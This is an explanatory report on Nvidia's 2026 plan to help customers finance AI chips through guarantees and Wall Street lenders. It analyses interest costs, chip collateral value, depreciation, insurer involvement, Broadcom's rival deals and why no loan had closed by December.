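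| Price of the chips | Interest rate | Annual payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 11% | $2.71 billion |
| $10 billion | 7% | $2.44 billion |
| $9.01 billion | 11% | $2.44 billion |

Cutting the rate from 11% to 7% saves the customer as much as a 10% discount on the chips would. If the customer borrows only 80% of the price, the saving is equivalent to a discount of about 8%.

Nvidia has good reasons to prefer this support to a discount. A 10% discount on a $10 billion sale costs it $1 billion for certain, and other customers would ask for the same terms. Support that costs at most $2.5 billion is cheaper on average as long as the chance of paying all of it is below 40%. Nvidia can also limit the support to customers who would otherwise struggle to buy. On the August call, Kress said price increases would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. Customers with strong credit would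 then pay more for their chips, while some with weaker credit got cheaper loans.

The extra 4 points of interest used to compensate investors for a risk that somebody still has to bear. In the earlier example of a laboratory that fails after two years, first-loss cover from Nvidia justified a cut of about 2 points. The rest of the cut would have to come from investors accepting less interest for the same risk. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* compares the plan with Google's decision in June to raise $85 billion by selling shares, which leaves Google's existing shareholders with a smaller part of any gains but adds no risk to the company. Nvidia's plan protects its profit margin by finding new investors to carry risk. Thompson thought the need for a backstop suggested that Huang believed in chips as an investment more than the market did.

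Thompson also saw competition as a motive for the offer. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which can cost less to buy. A customer short of capital may care more about a lower upfront price than about better performance later. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, similarly said in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* that Nvidia probably saw the plan as "another competitive moat". On this reading, much of the plan is ordinary competition for customers who would buy AI chips anyway, whether from Nvidia or a rival.

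Wang warns about what happens when credit tightens. If the interest rate returned to 11%, a new customer's payments would be 11% higher than at 7%, even if Nvidia kept its prices the same. At 13% they would be 17% higher. Nvidia does not control these rates, and the bond market was already weakening that summer. According to Stratechery, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had borrowed $194 billion by July 7, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Investors' orders for new bonds had fallen from five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice, and 86% of the bonds issued that year were trading at higher yields than when they were sold. The companies with the best credit were using up the money lenders were willing to lend just as Nvidia began seeking financing for companies with weaker credit.

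### How insurance and pension money would enter

Insurers and pension funds are attractive to Nvidia because they have a lot of money to invest for a long time. Someone who buys an annuity gives an insurer a lump sum in return for retirement income. Under the plan, the insurer could invest that money in bonds from a special-purpose vehicle that owns chips. A pension fund could buy the same bonds or put money into a credit fund run by KKR or Blackstone.

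Roytburg explains that such investors want assets that pay out over decades, to match the pensions and annuities they owe. Buildings suit them better than chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that lenders typically want full repayment of chip loans within three to five years. An insurer using such loans to cover 20 years of annuities would have to reinvest at least three times, at whatever interest rates it could then get.

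Some of the money could come more directly from individual investors, as executives indicated at the plan's launch. In Roytburg's summary, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine described a long-term idea in which savers would hold more private assets in their retirement plans. Managers of credit and infrastructure funds could then collect "a gazillion dollars" and spend it on data centers to rent to AI companies.

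If a customer stopped paying, whoever held the debt would bear any loss beyond what the owners' stake and Nvidia's support covered.

| Holder of the debt | Who bears its losses |
| --- | --- |
| Life insurer | Its shareholders, then its policyholders if its capital runs out |
| Pension fund with fixed benefits | The employer that has to make up the shortfall, and possibly the members |
| Fund in a personal retirement account | The saver |

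In May 2026, before the plan existed, Michael Burry diagrammed a version of this chain for a $5.4 billion xAI chip deal that Apollo arranged. In his diagram, which The Deep Dive describes in *Burry Maps the Pipeline*, Nvidia records the revenue, Apollo collects fees, and retirees unknowingly bear the credit risk. The retirees depend on $103 billion of assets with no observable market price, in a structure with 16 times leverage.

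If that means the insurer's assets are 16 times its capital, the capital can absorb losses of up to about 6% of those assets. The xAI deal would be about 5% of the $103 billion. If the insurer held the whole deal and lost 46% of it, as the unsupported lenders do in the example above, it would lose more than a third of its capital, but retirees would still get their annuities. The annuities would be at risk if about 14% of the insurer's assets were in such loans and all of them failed together. Burry, who has bet that Nvidia's shares will fall, is right that losses beyond the insurer's capital would fall on retirees, but one bad deal would not cause losses that large.

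Insurers may be exposed to AI through more than their chip loans. Roytburg reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related financing made up nearly a quarter of new investment-grade debt in the United States. An insurer that holds a chip loan probably also owns bonds issued by the cloud companies that rent computing to the same laboratories.

Thompson worried mainly about the kind of money involved. Venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail, but pension funds and insurers also look for safety. Their losses may also take longer to appear, because a private loan can stay at full value in a fund's accounts until the borrower misses a payment, whereas a fall in Nvidia's share price is visible the same day.

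He compared the plan to the financing of the Northern Pacific, an American railroad, in the early 1870s. The banker Jay Cooke received a 12% commission on the bonds he sold for it, plus some of its stock. When other institutions refused the bonds, he sold them to the public, and between sales he lent the railroad his depositors' money. In September 1873 he ran out of buyers, and his bank's failure set off a financial panic. Pension savings are harder to withdraw quickly than bank deposits, so slow losses are more likely than a sudden run. But the commission is a fair parallel, because it rewarded Cooke for selling bonds whether or not the railroad could repay them.

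### Whether the customers can pay

All of these investors depend on what users pay for AI. Nvidia wrote in a blog post that "the demand is real", and on the August call Kress cited the laboratories' rapidly growing usage as evidence but did not give their revenue or losses. Huang added that the laboratories were selling their output at a profit.

UBS's *Robust demand remains key to AI trade despite financing concerns* reports that cloud revenue at the largest US cloud companies grew by an average of 48% in the second quarter, up from 40% in the first, and that customers had ordered another $2.3 trillion of computing in advance. UBS regarded circular financing as a risk to watch but thought demand was strong enough to outweigh it.

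These figures show that customers want computing, but they are weaker evidence that users will pay for it. When an AI developer rents computing from Microsoft, the rent counts as cloud revenue whether the money came from its subscribers or its investors. UBS also notes that a few AI developers have promised nearly half of the $2.3 trillion, or about $1 trillion.

OpenAI's customers would have to pay $73 billion to $117 billion a year to cover the Nvidia systems it uses or plans to use, if those systems were financed over five years at 7%. Kress put that existing and planned use at about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt is roughly $25 billion for the generation it was selling in mid-2026 and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so 12 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $480 billion. Covering the annual payments would take 300 million to 490 million subscribers at $20 a month, or the equivalent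 revenue from businesses.

The chips will arrive over several years, so the payments may not all fall in the same year. But the calculation leaves out buildings, electricity, staff and OpenAI's other suppliers, including Broadcom, whose plan names both OpenAI and Anthropic as possible users. Anthropic is buying more than a fifth of the AI chips that Google expects to ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Stratechery. Lenders to Nvidia's, Broadcom's and Google's customers may each judge their own deal carefully and still be counting on the future income of the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

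For now, investors pay for much of the computing. Kress said that venture capitalists had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026 and that such companies spend about 70% of their funding on computing. That would be about $280 billion, while Nvidia's total revenue in the six months to July was $178 billion. The companies may take years to spend the money, and not all of it goes to Nvidia. Sales to users were also growing. Nearly 20 AI startups had annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 about half a year earlier. But the industry still raises so much from investors that it hasn't yet shown it can pay for its computing without them.

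Huang made a much stronger claim at the end of the call, saying he had heard that $50 billion data centers were now earning back their cost in less than a year. If that were typical, data center owners could double their capacity every year using their earnings, without borrowing. Nvidia expected customers' demand to grow about that fast. Yet Kress had just explained that the laboratories could not finance their growth alone. They might want to grow even faster, or Huang may have heard about an exceptional case, but a lender should not assume returns like these.

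### Purchases that would have happened anyway

The plan's effect on chip sales depends on how laboratories use the cheaper loans. A laboratory may buy chips it would have bought anyway, in which case Nvidia's sales don't change. It may also buy chips earlier, or buy more than it ever would have without the plan.

| Purchases, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
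| Without the plan | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Cheap credit brings purchases forward | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Cheap credit adds purchases | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

Nobody can tell from Nvidia's revenue in the first two years whether cheap credit is bringing purchases forward or adding to them. If it is only bringing them forward, orders collapse in the third year, while the laboratory is still repaying its loans. Additional purchases are better for Nvidia, but they are safe for lenders only if users pay for the extra computing.

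Nvidia's forecasts give a rough idea of how much demand depends on its support. Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in fiscal 2028 and that limited supply would hold it to about 70%. If fiscal 2027 revenue is roughly $400 billion, customers would want $800 billion of products the following year and Nvidia could deliver $680 billion. Laboratories that need its financial backing would account for about $170 billion of those sales. If the customers' forecasts include these laboratories' orders, demand without them would be $630 billion. Nvidia would then have $50 billion of unsold supply instead of a $120 billion shortage, but its revenue would still grow by 58%.

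By that estimate, most of Nvidia's expected growth does not depend on lending to weak customers, which supports Moore's side of the argument. During a shortage, a cheaper loan also mainly changes who gets the chips, because another buyer is waiting. But the shortage is one of the main reasons to think lenders are safe, and it depends on customers who need Nvidia's help. Customers may also exaggerate their needs during a shortage to get a larger allocation.

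Kress said that the remaining three-quarters of Nvidia's chips would go to investment-grade customers or to companies that such a customer backs. That share is less safe than it sounds, because part of it also depends on AI developers. The largest cloud companies provide about half of Nvidia's revenue, and a few AI developers placed nearly half of those companies' advance orders. If the cloud companies use their Nvidia chips in the same proportion, another quarter of Nvidia's revenue depends on the developers indirectly. This estimate is crude, because cloud companies also buy other chips and some of the same developers may be included in both one-quarter shares. However, if a developer failed, Microsoft or Amazon would still have to pay for chips it had ordered, though it would probably order fewer the next year.

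Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at the Danish bank Saxo, took a middle position. She wrote that Nvidia's commitments did "not automatically make the revenue circular", but that investors now had to consider its customers' credit as well as its chip shipments (Edwards, 2026, *Nvidia's massive future spending commitments 'make the company's risk profile more complex'*). Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities was more skeptical. He told Axios that the optimists were assuming "infinite demand for AI" and that somebody would eventually question it.

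As long as chips stayed scarce, other buyers would probably take any that a struggling AI lab gave up, so even badly judged loans could look sound.

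## September and October 2026: lenders ask what a used chip is worth

A lender making a five-year loan in the fall of 2026 had to plan for the end of the shortage, and many lenders put the chips' value at that point lower than Nvidia did. Reuters reported on October 1 that bankers and asset managers doubted the chips could serve as long-term collateral, and that some wanted larger guarantees than Nvidia had outlined in August (Gulf Times, *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom*, 2026).

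### Three or four years, or ten

Nvidia claims its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade. "Wall Street is much more conservative," said Tony Trzcinka, a senior portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management. Some banks and investors assume the chips lose their value within three or four years, because there is too little history to justify a longer period, according to posttoday's *Nvidia เจอ Wall Street เบรกแผนใช้ชิปค้ำประกันการกู้เงินหนุน AI* (2026), a Thai summary of the Reuters story.

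Whether the chips cover the debt depends on their assumed life. In the earlier example, a vehicle buys $10 billion of chips and still owes $5.6 billion after two years and $2 billion after five. The table assumes that the chips lose the same amount of value each year.

| Assumed life of the chips | Value after two years, $ billion | Against $5.6 billion owed | Value after five years, $ billion | Against $2 billion owed |
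| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 3.3 | 2.3 short | 0 | 2.0 short |
| 4 years | 5.0 | 0.6 short | 0 | 2.0 short |
| 6 years | 6.7 | 1.1 to spare | 1.7 | 0.3 short |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 2.4 to spare | 5.0 | 3.0 to spare |

A lender who expects the chips to last ten years has little need of a guarantee, but one who assumes three or four would lend less, demand faster repayment or ask someone else to cover any shortfall. Trzcinka expected investors to want higher interest rates, more collateral and stricter repayment protections.

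Three banking sources went further, telling Reuters that Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal unless an investment-grade customer, such as a large technology firm, provided enough revenue to cover the debt. They knew about the plan but did not work for the six firms that had signed up to it, so their doubts are better evidence of what other banks would accept than of what Apollo or KKR thought. Lenders also have a reason to sound doubtful when they are negotiating for better terms.

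Still, the deals in preparation fit what they said. One source said tens of billions of dollars of loans were likely to carry strong guarantees and contracts. As a precedent, posttoday cites an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan supported by a contract with Meta. Meta can pay its rent whether or not the chips hold their value, so the loan is weak evidence that lenders trust chips as collateral.

Nvidia had presented the plan mainly as help for laboratories that lack the credit to borrow cheaply. If lenders insist on an investment-grade tenant, the money will go mostly to projects that already have one. If they insist on a guarantee from Nvidia instead, its support could approach the $125 billion that was only a theoretical maximum in August.

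The plan's backers wanted a market like the one for leased aircraft. Airlines fly a passenger jet for 20 years or more, and a lender that repossesses one can move it to another airline and check its price against decades of sales. Reuters' sources said the market was not ready to treat Nvidia's chips that way. Jeffrey Gundlach, chief executive of the bond investor DoubleLine, had made a similar objection in August. The Next Web's *Jeff Gundlach says making AI chips an asset class* (2026) quotes him asking, "Assets of unknown life as collateral for long term debt?" An unknown life is a smaller problem if the borrower repays well before the chips could plausibly become worthless, but it is a serious one for a loan like the one in the example, which leaves a large payment until the end.

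Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that its computing systems were "productive, durable and fungible". "Fungible" here means that one customer's capacity can serve another. The spokesperson also said financing structures would "vary as this market develops", which did not rule out larger guarantees.

### Insurers as another source of support

Nvidia was also looking for other companies to take on some of the risk. On September 29 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had talked to insurers about loans backed by its chips. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to any deals, according to *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

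Under one idea, an insurer would pay a neocloud's lender if the neocloud defaulted and the chips sold for less than the debt. Nvidia was working on a possible structure with Howden Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. At least one insurer had received Nvidia's figures on chip depreciation and its estimates of the future value of computing power. It had also considered joining groups of insurers, hedge funds and asset managers that would back financing deals together.

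In the example, where the chips sell for $3 billion after two years, full cover would pay the lender $2.6 billion. With a 5% chance of default each year, the insurer would need about $130 million a year in premiums to cover its expected loss. Premiums on 20 such loans would total $2.6 billion a year, enough to pay for one default. If a slump bankrupted 40% of the borrowers, the insurer would owe $20.8 billion, or eight years of those premiums. Lloyd's faced many such claims at once in the 1970s, when IBM brought out a better machine.

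Nvidia decides when a better chip comes out. Unicus Research (2026), in *The NVIDIA BOOBY-TRAP?*, wrote of Nvidia's chips, "They age with replacement chips." An insurer that uses Nvidia's data to set premiums is relying on a company whose next product could make those data obsolete. If Nvidia joined a group of insurers and shared their losses, it would have more reason to give them cautious estimates, but it would also take back some of the risk.

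Some start-ups already sell "residual value insurance", which protects large chip buyers if their chips lose value faster than expected. Lee Harris, the Financial Times' insurance correspondent, said that many large traditional insurers had reached their limit for exposure to AI companies, and that the insurance industry is small compared with the sums going into AI. Insurers might pass some of the risk to hedge funds, but the funds would also want to be paid for taking it.

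The day before the report, Nvidia added a record $150 billion to its share buyback program, more than the theoretical maximum of its support for the loans. It could afford to carry some of the risk itself, so its talks with insurers suggest that it would rather not.

### How long the hardware works

Chips rarely wear out within the life of a loan. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips on September 21, after about nine years. Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 after about eight years, and both companies had retired the K80 after about seven. They retired all of these chips for reasons other than failure.

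Some critics think the chips fail much faster. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives an annual failure rate of roughly 9%, based on Meta's account of training Llama 3. In 54 days, Meta's 16,384 H100s had 419 unplanned stoppages. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72. Those 220 events work out to about 9 per 100 chips a year. But Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that engineers can clear most memory errors with a restart.

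He prefers to count how many chips operators had to replace. On Delta, a university supercomputer, they replaced only four A100s and two H100s, which works out to 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. With just two replacements, the true rate for H100s could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year, but 9% is very unlikely. Serious faults were also rare in a larger sample. Oak Ridge National Laboratory kept 27,756 V100s busy more than 80% of the time over five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault too serious for the chip to correct.

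Software may limit a chip's life sooner than wear does. Nvidia argues that CUDA updates make installed chips more productive, and that customers' multi-year commitments are extending the A100's economic life "toward a decade". But in August 2025, Nvidia released CUDA 13.0 without support for the V100's design, eight years after that chip's launch. Owners can keep using older versions of CUDA, but they may not be able to run newer programs. If Nvidia treats the A100 the same way, support will end around 2028, two years short of a decade after its launch.

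### How much an old chip earns

Nvidia's best evidence that old chips still earn money is that customers were renting the A100 six years after its release. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said in The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* that V100s and A100s still bring in strong returns well beyond their expected lifespan. CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it benefits if lenders believe him. Even if he is right, lenders also need to know how quickly rental prices fall.

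Suppose the first year's rent is *R*, the rent falls by a share *d* each year, and the lender charges interest at rate *r*. The rent in year *t* can repay a loan of *R*(1 − *d*)^(*t* − 1) / (1 + *r*)^*t*. The sum of these amounts over all the years is the largest loan the rent can repay. The table uses the earlier example's $2.2 billion as the first year's rent and an interest rate of 8%.

| What happens to the rent | Total rent, $ billion | Loan it can repay, $ billion |
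| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same for four years, then stops | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Stays the same for ten years | 22.0 | 14.8 |
| Falls by 20% a year for ten years | 9.8 | 7.5 |

A chip that earns rent for ten years, with the rent falling by a fifth each year, supports about the same loan as one that earns a steady rent for four years. So Nvidia could be right that a chip earns for ten years, and a bank that counts on only four could still be lending the right amount. Zeoli thinks the argument about a chip's lifespan concerns "the wrong variable", because a GPU earns most of its money early.

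Accounting lives don't resolve this, because they don't change what tenants pay. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, and Zeoli gives the usual figure as six years, compared with the critics' three. On $10 billion of chips, the yearly cost is about $1.7 billion over six years and $3.3 billion over three. The longer life raises reported profit by about $1.7 billion a year for the first three years, then lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

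The critics' case for a faster schedule is stronger if they mean that companies should record more of the cost early. In the falling-rent example, 22% of the ten years' rent arrives in the first year, but a six-year schedule with equal charges records only 17% of the chips' cost that year. Profits can then look too high at the start, when the companies are buying the most chips, even if the chips stay useful for all six years. Zeoli also says that cloud companies' margins look too good for reasons other than the six-year life.

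Lenders' contracts are better evidence than accounts, because lenders lose money if they are wrong. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that CoreWeave's lenders had agreed to a schedule in which its GPUs lose value evenly over six years and have no scrap value at the end. Six years is longer than the three or four that Reuters' sources preferred. But the lenders could also count on rent from CoreWeave's customer contracts, so the chips were only part of their protection.

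### Why rents in a shortage say little about a glut

Nvidia's other evidence is the price of renting an H100. The hourly price on one-year contracts rose from about $1.70 to $2.35 by March 2026, and the median price across providers without a long commitment rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October 2025 and June 2026. These increases contradict any forecast that the H100 would lose value steadily over those months. However, they cover only a few months in the life of a chip that had already been on the market for about three years, and Nvidia chose which months to present.

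Suppose ten customers each want one chip and will pay up to $3 an hour, and a chip costs its owner $0.50 an hour to run. With only nine chips, customers bid against each other and the rent rises toward $3. With eleven, one chip is idle, and its owner would accept anything above $0.50. The other owners have to match that or lose their customers, so the rent falls toward $0.50. Adding two chips has cut the rent by more than 80%, although customers value computing as much as before. Real rents would move more slowly, because many customers sign contracts for several years and some need particular chips.

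Owners won't reduce the glut by switching their machines off, either, as long as the rent covers the running costs. Chips can therefore stay busy while their owners are unable to repay their loans. For example, an owner might buy a chip for $30,000, including its share of the server, borrow $24,000 at 8%, repayable over five years, and rent the chip out for 7,884 hours a year, or 90% of the time.

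| Rent per hour | Left after running costs, per year | Loan payment, per year | Left for the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.35 | $14,600 | $6,000 | $8,600 |
| $1.70 | $9,500 | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| $1.00 | $3,900 | $6,000 | $2,100 short |

At any rent between $0.50 and about $1.26 an hour, the chip stays in use but doesn't earn enough to repay the loan. These costs are invented, but they show why a used chip can be in constant demand and still be poor collateral.

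New chips also limit the rent on old ones. If one new chip does the work of *k* old ones, a tenant who can get the new chip won't pay more than 1/*k* of its rent for an old one. Nvidia reported rents of $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for the newer B200, or 2 to 2.6 times the H100's $2.70. If a tenant considers a B200 worth two H100s, and a glut cuts the B200's rent to $2 an hour, an H100 can earn at most $1. During a shortage this limit has little effect, because many tenants can't get a new chip at a price they are willing to pay.

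Repossessed chips would make a glut worse if lenders sold them all at once. By early 2025, FT中文网's *Inside the murky new AI chip economy* had warned that chips were unlikely to keep their value as collateral over the long term, because owners were reselling hardware and adding to supply. H100 rents have risen since then, which shows how hard it is to predict when chips will lose value. But a glut would still hurt a lender if it arrived at any time before the borrower had repaid.

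Nvidia may affect future rents, because it has promised to pay for capacity that some neoclouds can't rent to others. Those neoclouds will have less reason to cut their prices to fill empty machines, so rents could stay high for a while after demand weakens. These agreements can't explain much of the rise in rents up to June 2026, since the first payments under most of them are due in fiscal 2028.

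### Why resale prices are hard to find

Few large GPU systems are resold. According to Cape Fear Advisors, companies rarely dismantle or move a rack of GPUs once they have installed it. The credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also forbid these borrowers to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. That ban stops a struggling borrower from selling off the collateral, but it also leaves lenders with few sales to show what the collateral is worth.

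Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects a chip's value to depend on its second contract, the one that follows the first tenant's lease. The owner will accept any rent that is better than leaving a powered rack idle, and the tenant won't pay more than it would cost to produce the computing itself. Within that range, the rent depends on how much each side needs the other. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it. If Microsoft renewed a lease at a high rent, the rent might reflect Microsoft's own needs that year more than what a new tenant would pay. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer provided a smaller share of its revenue, 40%.

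After a default, the lender may also need the people who run the machines. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, arranged by Morgan Stanley in June 2025, that gives the lenders the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it out until they recover their money. The cluster's value would depend on how it had been set up, how well it was performing and whether its operators stayed. Lenders can't see most of this from outside. Two clusters with identical chips could fetch very different rents, so even a reliable index of GPU prices wouldn't be enough to value a cluster.

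### Broadcom promises more to lenders

Broadcom got large deals done by guaranteeing much of the debt. In the first deal, worth $35 billion, the vehicle buys Google's TPUs (AI chips that Broadcom helps develop) and leases them to Anthropic, according to *Round #46*, an issue of the newsletter Debt Serious.

The second deal, for $63 billion, followed on October 26. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new special-purpose vehicle will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the collateral. Blackstone is the only committed provider of second-lien debt, which is repaid from the collateral only after the first-lien debt. Broadcom's residual-value support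 equals the amount of first-lien debt.

Broadcom's filings give the formula for the two guarantees. If the guarantee falls due, Broadcom owes either 85% or 72.5% of the outstanding lease balance, depending on the agreement, minus whatever the equipment sells for. In the example with a $5.6 billion balance and chips that sell for $3 billion, it would pay:

- at 85%, $4.76 billion − $3 billion = $1.76 billion
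- at 72.5%, $4.06 billion − $3 billion = $1.06 billion

If the chips sold for only $1 billion, Broadcom would pay $2 billion more in each case. The lenders would lose the same amount as before, $0.84 billion at 85% or $1.54 billion at 72.5%. Their loss would shrink only if the chips sold for more than the guaranteed amount. If the two lease balances initially equal the total financing of $98 billion, Broadcom's guarantees would start at between $71 billion and $83 billion, before any money from resale.

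Broadcom's 85% and Nvidia's 25% can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Broadcom's figure is the least that lenders would get back from reselling the chips and from Broadcom combined. Nvidia's figure might be the most it would add to the resale money, or the lowest resale price it would guarantee. In the example, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion on the first reading, which is more than Broadcom would pay, and nothing on the second.

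The two companies' percentages may also apply to different amounts. Broadcom's guarantee shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. If the debt falls from $8 billion to $2 billion, the 85% guarantee falls from $6.8 billion to $1.7 billion. If Nvidia's 25% applies to the chips' original cost of $10 billion, it stays at $2.5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion of debt left at the end.

The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the 25% in two ways, which would be different promises. The first is that the chips will keep at least a quarter of their original value throughout the lease. The second is that Nvidia absorbs the first losses before lenders are exposed.

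The two guarantees can be compared more fairly by assuming that the chips in the example sell for nothing. Nvidia would then pay $2.5 billion on either reading, and the lenders would lose $3.1 billion. With Broadcom's guarantee, they would lose $0.84 billion or $1.54 billion. Lenders who mainly fear a glut therefore have good reason to prefer Broadcom's terms. Those who lend against TPUs may also need the extra protection more, since a repossessed TPU probably has fewer potential users than an Nvidia GPU.

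If Broadcom's support covers exactly the first-lien debt, the banks depend mainly on Broadcom's credit and have less reason to worry about Anthropic's. Blackstone, the second-lien lender, is at much greater risk. At 85%, the first-lien lenders in the example would be owed $4.76 billion and the second-lien lender $0.84 billion. The chips would have to sell for more than $4.76 billion before the second-lien lender recovered anything.

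Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, as reported in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. This is a simple form of vendor financing. If Anthropic used the loan to pay its rent, each payment would reduce the balance that Broadcom guarantees, but Anthropic would owe Broadcom that money instead.

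## November and December 2026: no loan closed, and Nvidia grows more selective

By the end of October, Broadcom had announced two financings worth $98 billion, while Nvidia's plan had not produced a loan. The Wall Street Journal's *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported on November 18 that the six finance firms had deployed no capital under the plan. A Chinese summary of the story, 金融界's *华尔街承诺为英伟达动员5000亿美元融资，至今尚未投放一分钱* (2026), said Nvidia and the firms were still discussing a first loan secured on Nvidia's chips and did not expect to complete one before 2027. *Kevin O'Leary Says "The Bank Of Nvidia Is Closed"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) still described the pledge as undeployed on November 23, and nobody had reported a closed loan by early December.

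In August, a person familiar with the plan expected the first deals within months. Four months is a short time to arrange a multibillion-dollar loan on unfamiliar collateral, but Nvidia and the firms had not yet agreed how much of the risk Nvidia would take, and the other terms depend on that.

### What the six firms had signed

Jensen Huang was irate in June when Apollo and Blackstone announced the $35 billion financing for Broadcom, people close to the situation told Pitcher and colleagues. He had been discussing a similar program and thought it was moving too slowly, so he summoned Wall Street executives to California and asked for something bigger. He first wanted $1 trillion, according to 金融界.

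The resulting memorandums were a few pages long. They set a target, described the customers who might borrow, and said that Nvidia would consider guarantees project by project. None of the firms promised to raise a specific amount. The $500 billion figure therefore at least partly reflects the size of announcement Huang wanted, and it is poor evidence of how much the firms thought they could lend.

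### The dispute over 25%

Nvidia had offered to support up to 25% of a project, and investors wanted more. 金融界 describes the limit as a share of the project's cost. If that is accurate, it settles whether the percentage applies to the cost or to the loan, which Nvidia left open in August, but not whether Nvidia would cover the first losses or guarantee a minimum price for the chips.

Nvidia could afford to make concessions on a single sale. It expected a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The table uses 71%.

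| Nvidia's support, as a share of cost | Most it could pay on a $10 billion sale | Gross profit left after paying that | Most it could pay if investors funded all $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $4.6 billion | $125 billion |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $2.1 billion | $250 billion |
| 70% | $7.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $350 billion |

Even with a 70% guarantee, Nvidia would not lose money on a sale it could not otherwise have made. But guaranteeing 50% of the total could leave it owing more than its July shareholders' equity of $229 billion, before counting any guarantee it had already given. Later borrowers and their lenders would also ask for the same terms as the first loan.

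Lenders could get similar protection by lending less against the same chips. In the earlier example, a laboratory fails after two years with $5.6 billion still owed on chips that cost $10 billion. If the chips sell for only $2 billion, Nvidia would have to cover 36% of their original cost to repay the lenders in full. If the owners had put in $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion, the loan would have been $6.5 billion instead of $8 billion, and the debt after two years would be about $4.6 billion. The chip sale and first-loss cover of 25% would together repay nearly all of that.

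Someone would still have to supply the extra $1.5 billion. Nvidia has often done this for neoclouds. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Nvidia's purchases of neoclouds' shares help them pay for the part of their chips and projects that lenders will not finance. If Nvidia did the same here, its own cash would return to it as chip sales, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

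Borrowing also became more expensive that fall. In one week of October, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20%, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh. An investor who can earn 15% on those bonds will accept 7% or 8% on a new chip loan only if the loan is much safer. On $10 billion of chips financed over five years, payments at 15% would be $2.98 billion a year, 22% more than at 7%. Few customers would see that as help from Nvidia, so its plan to provide cheap credit needs either calmer markets or larger guarantees.

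### Nvidia's sales without the plan

Nvidia did not need the plan's money in 2026. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, up 20% from the previous quarter. Data-center sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, the group that includes neoclouds, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion. Nvidia also raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%.

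Colette Kress estimated that the major AI laboratories would provide about 15% of data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That would be roughly $60 billion. In August, she had expected laboratories that need Nvidia's financial backing to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. If that share still holds, their purchases would be about $185 billion under the new forecast.

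Judging by these two shares, which may not cover exactly the same companies, laboratories will have to finance something like $125 billion more a year. Fiscal 2028 begins in February 2027. If the first loan closes that spring and others follow quickly, the delay will have done Nvidia little harm. Otherwise, the laboratories will have to raise the money from shareholders, rent more from large cloud companies, or ask Nvidia for more direct help.

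### Kress takes over

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Nvidia released its first results without him on November 17 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation*). According to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), the board said on that day's call that it did not intend to bring Huang back, and Nvidia had begun looking for a permanent successor.

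Pitcher and colleagues found that investors increasingly doubted the plan would reach its target without him. He had recruited the firms personally, and a new chief executive could drop the plan or change its terms without breaking a contract.

Kress did not abandon the financing plan. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), she told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which customers' financing it should support and was strictly reviewing future investments, commitments and guarantees. She presented this as a clarification of existing terms, not a change of policy. In her account, Nvidia was becoming more selective about financing the AI boom but was not withdrawing from it.

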